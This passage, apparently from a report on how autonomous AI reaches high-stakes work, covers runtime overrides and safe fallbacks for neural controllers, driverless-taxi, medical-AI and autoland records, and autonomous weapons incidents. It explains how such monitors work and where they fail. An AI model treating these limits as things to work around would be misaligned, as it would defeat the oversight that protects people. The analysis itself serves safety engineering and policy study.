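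A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the monitor must brake before the clear road ahead falls below 27 metres. Engineers can verify this rule without understanding the neural network that steers the car.

The rule for switching is much harder to write when obstacles move, as they do in real traffic. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls this the key challenge. The monitor in that study calculates everywhere the car could be in the next moments and switches if any of those places overlaps an obstacle or the possible path of another car. If the rule is too cautious, the car will keep braking unnecessarily. The simple controller may also have to return control to the neural network.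 It never does so in the traditional design, so Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control and retrain the network in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). One of their examples was an artificial pancreas.

An override can make a system much more reliable. Suppose an AI controller steers towards disaster once in 1,000 hours, and the override fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Disaster then follows once in ten million hours. An override that good would just meet the strictest industrial standard, SIL 4, and engineers could demonstrate its reliability with 30,000 staged emergencies. They could not demonstrate the AI controller's reliability this way, because no one can list all the situations in which it might go wrong.

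The multiplication is again valid only if the failures are independent. A simple controller is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a neural network, but if both rely on one camera and it misses a pedestrian, neither will brake. An override can also enforce only the limits that someone can write down. For example, a dose limit on an infusion pump can block a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug.

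### Somewhere safe to stop

An override needs a safe state to put the machine in. For a car, that is usually a stop at the side of the road. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two control programs disagreed, and a proposed reactor system that would shut the reactor down. On the Airbus A310, the computers that move the slats and flaps on the wings could disconnect, because the crew had other procedures for landing safely.

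An aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps a fighter jet from hitting the ground by rolling it and pulling up. This removes the immediate danger, but someone still has to fly the plane afterwards. Without a pilot, the fallback must also find a runway and land, as emergency landing systems do, so it is no longer simple.

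A fired missile may have no safe state unless its makers gave it a way to abort. Before launch, the obvious fallback is to hold fire. That is safe if the uncertain target may be a bus, but not if it is an incoming missile seconds away from a ship carrying 200 people.

### Which jobs suit which design

Voting across repeated runs of a model suits long, exact work in which the system can wait for the votes before acting, such as converting thousands of prescriptions to a new hospital's units or checking the steps for shutting down a chemical plant. It helps little with judgments that depend on one ambiguous piece of evidence, because every run sees the same evidence.

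Letting an agent decline cases suits work that is mostly routine and can wait for a person, such as screening X-rays or reviewing repeat prescriptions. An agent that has to act within seconds doesn't have time to consult anyone.

Overrides work well for machines that can stop safely and whose dangers engineers can express as speeds, distances, temperatures or amounts. Warehouse vehicles, industrial robots and slow shuttle buses are good examples.

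A drug-dosing system can combine these designs. If the agent declines the fifth of cases it is least sure of, it might give one wrong dose in 1,000. If one in a hundred of those wrong doses would be fatal, and the pump's limits block nine out of ten of the fatal ones, about one dose in a million kills a patient. The system would then meet the limit on deaths with a model that is still only 99% accurate. But the remaining errors are those where the agent was confident and the dose was within the pump's limits, so the true death rate could be much higher than this calculation suggests. The hospital would still need about three million doses without a death to confirm the rate, so these designs shorten the wait for a good enough model more than the time needed to prove the system is safe.

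Simple controllers that can override an AI model help least when the model chooses human targets. A controller can keep a weapon from firing outside an agreed area or after an agreed time, but it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer inside that area. If it could, the weapon would not need the AI model for that choice.

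## How long did driverless cars, medical AI and automatic flight take?

Machines already do some dangerous civilian work with full autonomy. Driverless cars took 34 years to go from an early demonstration to a public taxi service, and programs that detect diabetic eye disease took 22 years to get a licence. Engineers first landed an aircraft automatically in 1937, but the FAA did not certify a system that can land a plane when no pilot is able to until 2020, and airliners still carry two pilots. The error rates that regulators accepted vary even more than the delays. The licensed eye-disease program misses about one in eight patients who have the disease.

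### From a 1986 truck to a taxi service

Carnegie Mellon University's 1986 truck was a slow research vehicle. In 1995, two of the university's researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the distance while they worked the pedals. That is less than two nines (99%) of reliability, and the trip was mostly on open highway with a person ready to take the wheel.

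In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle to finish a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best entrant covered seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a mock city course with junctions and other traffic. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, with engineers from those contests.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Waymo began testing cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2017. It launched a paid service there in 2018, mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Arizona required little more than a written assurance that the cars complied with the law, so Waymo largely decided the timing. In San Francisco, Waymo could not charge for driverless rides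 at all hours until California's regulators allowed it in August 2023.

Karpathy's flawless ride around Palo Alto came about six years before the Phoenix service opened, a gap that fits the march of nines.

### How many driverless taxis there are now

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

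The best public data come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, up 50% from a year earlier. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no rider on board.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat, and removed that employee from some cars in January 2026. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, it now serves eight cities in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco area still have supervising drivers. In November Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, but IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) warns that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. Waymo's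 figure is well above Bloomberg's estimate of the fleet it was running in Texas two months earlier.

China has fleets of similar size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), which adds that Pony AI still loses money. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's Apollo Go operates or tests in 30 cities and has covered more than 390 million kilometres. Some of that distance was covered with a safety driver in the car. About 240 million of the first 350 million kilometres were fully driverless.

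### What the companies had promised

Executives expected these numbers much sooner.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the Phoenix public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: robotaxis without steering wheels in service by 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
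| Lyft's John Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave almost all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| Waymo, 2018: capacity for a million trips a day by 2022 | About 51,000 a day in California in September 2026 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 1,507 driverless cars registered in Texas in November 2026 |

Herger gives a figure of four million rides a month across the United States in a headline, with a question mark. Even that would be about 133,000 rides a day, less than a seventh of what Waymo had forecast for four years earlier.

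Brin's forecast is the hardest to judge. Waymo had begun giving selected Phoenix families free rides by 2017, with an employee at the wheel, so he was right if supervised rides count. The other forecasters promised large fleets and missed by far more.

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to reduce to rules. Within six years, Google's cars were driving on California streets. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write the rules down, but machine learning made it unnecessary to write all of them.

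### Crashes and injuries

Waymo has the strongest published safety record. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are more common, and the cars had 96% fewer of them (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

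Waymo employees wrote the paper, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require companies to file. Many minor injuries are never reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human drivers' rate for crashes with any injury. A smaller adjustment would shrink Waymo's advantage. Under-reporting is a much smaller problem for serious injuries.

Human drivers have older cars on average, as critics also point out, but this explains very little of the gap in injury claims between them and Waymo. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment.

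The peer-reviewed comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, then stopped them for more than two months in 2026, so its freeway record is short. Crash rates can also leave out dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software.

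No other operator has published comparable evidence on injuries. In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its unsupervised taxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the 3/*n* rule, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. The distance is about a tenth of the 3.9 million miles without a reported injury needed to show that a car matches the human rate. Tesla claimed a million unsupervised miles by September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its claim of 10 million in December may include supervised driving.

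Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months. The four in driverless service happened at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

Public evidence on the safety of driverless cars in China comes mostly from the companies themselves. Baidu's Robin Li puts Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). This ratio does not separate minor crashes from fatal ones. Insurance prices are better evidence, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50%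 in 2025.

### Can the mileage settle the death rate?

Two hundred million miles is still too few to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the American average. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo over that distance, the 95% upper bound would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, above the 2025 average of 1.10. Waymo would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, according to RAND's estimate.

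Waymo's cars have been involved in two fatal crashes, though they seem not to have caused either. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Counting two deaths raises the upper bound to 6.3/*n*, which falls below the human average after about 570 million miles. At the rate Waymo drives in California alone, the remaining 370 million miles would take just under three years, and its fleets elsewhere will shorten that.

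This test is somewhat unfair to Waymo because it counts every death in any crash involving a Waymo, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. On the other hand, the test treats every version of the software as the same driver. Judging by the injury data, Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but nobody has yet measured that directly.

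### Help from a distance

When a driverless Waymo taxi meets something it cannot interpret, such as a lane blocked by a delivery van, it sends its camera views and a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or proposes a path, and the car continues to control its own steering and brakes. An AI agent that passes uncertain cases to a person works the same way.

Hubbard reports 161,824 of these stops in California between July and September 2026, more than one a minute and about one for every 200 miles. Waymo's cars asked for help as often per mile as in the previous quarter, but they evidently became safer. Collisions of every kind, including the slightest contact, fell from 291 to 201, even though the cars drove 18% further.

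The cars still meet the definition of full autonomy, because no remote worker approves each manoeuvre or watches closely enough to prevent a crash. It is less clear whether Tesla's taxis meet it. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical reading of federal crash reports, Motorhead (2026) found five cases in which a remote operator had intervened, and questioned whether the taxis are as autonomous as Tesla says.

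Remote help also means a whole fleet can fail at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a lost connection to Baidu's servers. Other drivers ran into some of the cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Baidu had still not published the cause when 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared in September.

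China then suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan's suburbs in August. A draft national standard now requires a car that loses its connection to handle the situation by itself.

A car can usually fall back on stopping, but whether that is safe depends on where it stops. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo had no part in the crash and kept its permits.

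### An eye test that is wrong one time in ten

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. This damage can eventually cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm. A nurse or assistant photographs both eyes, and the program's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat screening in 12 months.

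The evidence was a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. For the 819 with complete results, they compared the program's diagnosis with that of an expert reading centre, which used more detailed images. The program detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (sensitivity; 95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (specificity; 95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%). The targets, set before the trial, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

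If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the program detects 87 of them, misses 13, and sends about 84 healthy people to a specialist. That is about 97 mistakes, an error rate near 10%, and about half of the referrals are false alarms.

This was acceptable because the average error does far less damage than it would if the program chose the treatment, so the program's break-even error rate is much higher. A healthy patient with a false alarm loses an afternoon, and a specialist corrects the mistake before anyone treats the eye. A patient whose disease the program missed should have another test within a year, and the disease usually advances slowly. Still, some of these patients will lose sight that an earlier referral would have saved, and the program may misread the same eye again the next year.

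The usual alternative was also poor, since roughly half of Americans with diabetes miss the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 young patients. Everyone offered the AI test at a routine diabetes appointment completed it, while 22% of the control group, who were referred to an eye specialist, had an examination within six months. At those rates, an AI test that detects 87% of cases would find far more disease than referral, even if the specialists missed nothing.

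Accuracy alone can't explain why this took until 2018. In 1996 Gardner, Keating and colleagues, in *Automatic detection of diabetic retinopathy using an artificial neural network*, reported a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%, which would have met the targets of the 2018 trial. But they had only compared the program's results on a few hundred images with one ophthalmologist's opinion. Much of the work in the next 22 years went into showing that a program could do as well on unselected patients, using photographs taken by staff who had never used such a camera.

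A licence did not bring wide use either. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found only about 15,000 claims for AI tests of this kind by mid-2023, although the United States has more than 30 million diabetics. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for a program that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence.

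### Repeat prescriptions and insulin

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system, made by the start-up Doctronic, asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not for controlled painkillers, drugs for attention disorders or injections.

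Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. If they objected to none, the 3/*n* rule would show that the objectionable rate was probably below 1.2%, a far higher limit than one in a million. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That leaves four disagreements, which is consistent with a true rate of nearly 2%. However, urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, and a disagreement is not necessarily a harmful error.

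Utah could accept such loose evidence because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken it for months. Refusing a renewal also has risks, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may stop treatment. An agent that started new drugs or changed doses would have neither advantage, so the Utah trial is weak evidence that such an agent will soon follow.

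In 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that automatically adjusts the wearer's background dose of this dangerous drug. It does so every five minutes, even during sleep, using readings from a glucose sensor, though the wearer still has to enter meals. Bergenstal and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 124 people for 12,389 patient-days and recorded no severe low-blood-sugar episodes. That implies a rate of at most about one episode per patient every 11 years. Many people who dose themselves have such episodes more often.

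The pump's control algorithm does one job, and the sensor reveals a mistake within minutes, usually in time to reduce the next dose. A hospital agent that prescribes heart drugs, antibiotics and chemotherapy would rarely get feedback that fast.

### Landing without a pilot

A US Army aircraft landed automatically at Wright Field in Ohio in 1937. In 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers, at Heathrow. Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, but the crew still chooses the runway, sets up the approach, watches the instruments and takes over if something looks wrong.

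Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft, can land a plane without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It picks a runway based on distance, fuel, weather and terrain. It then announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lowers the wheels and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts off the engine.

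Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland switched on automatically, and they decided to let it continue. It landed the plane safely near Denver. Although Autoland is licensed as an autonomous system, this landing was strictly speaking supervised, because both pilots were conscious and could have taken over.

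Regulators could accept the landing system because, without it, the passengers will very probably die if the only pilot of a small plane collapses. A system that failed in one emergency out of ten would still save most of them. The more demanding requirement is that Autoland must not take control from a healthy pilot and cause a crash. Garmin reduced that danger by letting the pilot switch Autoland off.

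### Why airliners keep their pilots

In 2020 Airbus finished a test programme in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself, using cameras to find the runway. Pilots were on board throughout. US rules still require at least two pilots on every airliner, and no regulator has licensed an airliner to fly passengers without a pilot.

Airline crews are very hard to improve on. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. An automated system that replaced the crew would have to match that record, and testing alone cannot show that it meets the FAA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours.

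The crew is also the fallback for the automation. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The pilots stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. In October 2018 a faulty sensor made the software of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX push the nose down repeatedly. The crew cut power to the system that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta. The next day a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft but did not cut the power, and 189 people died. These cases can be used to argue for or against keeping pilots, but removing pilots would require another fallback for every failure that crews now handle.

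Regulators have not agreed to remove even one of the two pilots. Airlines and manufacturers had proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Among other risks, a lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes.

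### What shortened the waits

| Task | Early demonstration | Licensed or opened for routine use | Delay | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 1986 | 2020, Phoenix | 34 years | Mapped areas; a car can usually stop; human drivers often crash |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2018 | 22 years | One disease and two answers; a specialist checks each referral; many patients had no test |
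| Landing a small plane in an emergency | 1937 | 2020 | 83 years | Used only in emergencies; a healthy pilot can cancel it; the alternative is usually a crash |
| Flying an airliner without pilots | 2020 | Not yet | At least 6 years | None of these applies |

The delays depend heavily on which demonstration is counted as the first. Driving took 13 years if counted from DARPA's city contest in 2007. The delay for eye disease is only two years if counted from Google's 2016 demonstration of a much more accurate neural network. The 83 years for landing include decades in which nobody was trying to build a system for passengers to use. The order of the last two rows is more informative than the numbers because much of the engineering overlaps. Regulators allowed a machine to land a plane alone when the pilot was already incapacitated, but refused when two healthy pilots were doing the job well.

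Driverless cars took decades to develop, but so did robots for lower-consequence work, so the lag between them was shorter than the full delay. Robots have been able to find their way around a room since Shakey, a research machine of the late 1960s, but the first to sell widely, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, appeared in 2002. That took more than 30 years, about as long as driving did. Waymo's public service in Phoenix followed 18 years after the Roomba. Some of that lag comes from the higher stakes, since a vacuum cleaner can bump into furniture without hurting anyone, but much of it comes from the greater difficulty of driving at speed among moving people.

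## Why are weapons that choose their own targets already in use?

In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The Roomba robot vacuum went on sale 22 years later, an example of autonomy reaching high-stakes work before lower-consequence work. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict autonomous weapons, calls such weapons "a half-century-old reality".

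Weapons that choose their own targets are the best counterexample to the claim that lethal work will be the last to become autonomous. How much they weaken that claim depends on which decisions each weapon makes without a human.

| Weapon | What people decide | What the weapon decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | When to switch on automatic mode | Which incoming objects to shoot, and when |
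| Patriot missile battery in automatic mode | Where to put it and when to switch it on | Which radar tracks are threats, and when to fire |
| Harpy anti-radar drone | The area to search | Which radar to hit |
| Drone with last-stretch guidance | The target | How to steer to it |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, as reported | Which petrol station to fly to | Which object there to hit |

### Guns, interceptors and radar hunters

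Phalanx combines a radar, a computer and a rapid-fire gun. The radar measures the speed and course of nearby objects, and the computer picks out those that could hit the ship. If the ship first detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. A sailor who took 10 seconds to check the screen would use half of that time.

The job is also narrow. Very few harmless objects fly fast and low straight at a warship, and older systems such as the Patriot apply fixed rules that engineers can trace afterwards. Mistakes still happen. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

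Israel's Harpy, in service since about 1990, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto a target with its warhead. Its operators choose the area without knowing which radars are there. The Harpy detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and attacks any radar that matches. In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, the security analyst Zak Kallenborn explains that this works fairly well because a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar. He considers weapons that rely on a camera much more prone to error. The Harpy still can't detect whether a radar is beside a hospital.

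### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends bases and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The crew's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited contact with units that might have corrected the mistake.

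Ten days later a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a supervising officer saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

People were supervising both times. In the first case they approved the software's mistake, and in the second an order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

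The error rate depends heavily on whether one counts friendly flights or targets engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's main phase, and Patriots shot down two, or about one in 20,000. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, apparently destroying them all, so two of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. An automatic system that tracks thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile needs a very low false-alarm rate to avoid killing its own side. The US Army kept the Patriot because a missile that got through could have killed far more than three people.

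### What happened in Libya

Many accounts date the first attack on people by an autonomous drone to Libya in 2020, based on a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating fighters and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

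Headlines overstated that passage, which groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions and leaves unclear which weapon attacked whom. The panel described the Kargu-2's autonomous capabilities but did not show that anyone had used them, and it did not attribute any particular death to the drone. STM has said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Libya is therefore weak evidence of autonomous killing, but good evidence that a weapon advertised as capable of it had reached a war.

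### Steering the last kilometre in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns drones whose targets people choose. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and jamming often cuts the signal as the drone nears the enemy. Russia and Ukraine have both increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then steers the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres per second.

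Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Her figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

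Armies release little data that could confirm this estimate, and even an 80% success rate is below one nine (90%). But many misses hurt nobody, and a hit rate does not measure how often drones strike the wrong vehicle, the error that a requirement would limit. These drones also do not meet the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, since a person has already selected the target.

The improvement led Ukraine to want many more AI-guided drones. Breaking Defense (2025) put the country's AI-guided drones at about 10,000, or 0.5% of drone purchases, and reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Making half of a fixed number of drones three or four times as likely to hit would roughly double total hits.

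Experts disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons were already in use in Ukraine. In a 2024 Scientific American article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "pretty well accepted" that they were. But in the March 2025 interview *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (Nover), Bondar said that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots". Part of the disagreement may be about what "autonomous" means, because a drone can follow a target without a radio link even when a person chose the target.

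### A test in "Terminator mode"

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked with no human decision. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

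No one watched the attacks, because the drones sent back no video. InternetUA (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and that the testers concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it. The account comes from someone who makes drones for a living, and it doesn't include how many targets the drones missed or misidentified.

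### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

A better-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported on the investigation for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Ukrainian officers and the forensic team, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks.

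The investigators thought so partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted data on the module from the attack included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six drones flew together and none was transmitting.

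Almost all of this information comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but that does not show what software they ran. Bondar still called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

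The drone failed to get round a building and blew up against a wall, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It did not mistake people for propane tanks, so better target recognition would not have prevented the crash. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up fuel tanks at a civilian petrol station, perhaps killing more people.

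How much the drone chose is also debatable. Someone who sends a drone to the tanks at one station has arguably selected a specific group of targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. A drone that could choose any fuel tank in the city would be a clearer case of full autonomy.

Ukraine is also testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those tests.

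### Why armies accept the errors

People also kill the wrong targets. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but the crew believed it was diving to attack. An artillery shell cannot recognise anything. Kramer reports that some experts therefore want to require AI in future weapons, since an imperfect decision before impact may be better than none.

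That argument depends on whether the army counts civilian cars hit per enemy vehicle destroyed or per drone launched. Suppose 100 piloted drones destroy 15 enemy vehicles and hit one civilian car, while 100 self-guided drones destroy 75 and hit five. Both kinds hit one civilian car for every 15 enemy vehicles, so a commander could call them equally safe. But if the army switched to self-guided drones and launched as many as before, it would hit five times as many civilian cars.

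Waiting for a person can also do more harm than the weapon's errors would, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. A human check may be impossible for an attack drone under jamming. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link usually fails, and the enemy also hunts the pilots. ARI accepts that jamming is the best military argument for autonomy but adds that mistakes are most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back.

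Restricting where a crude weapon operates can make it look accurate. Suppose that of every 100 people in a strip of front line, 99 are enemy soldiers who may lawfully be attacked. A drone that attacks everyone it detects there is right 99% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish lawful targets from other people. That accuracy comes from the officer's choice of strip. It falls if villagers return or the soldiers begin to surrender, and a drone with no data link could not be told of the change.

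The people at risk do not set the standard for reliability, either. A hospital that kills patients may have to compensate their families, and a regulator can close it, but the families in Zaporizhzhia had no say in how reliable the drone had to be. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed test drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. An army willing to hit petrol stations would hardly count harm to civilians as an error.

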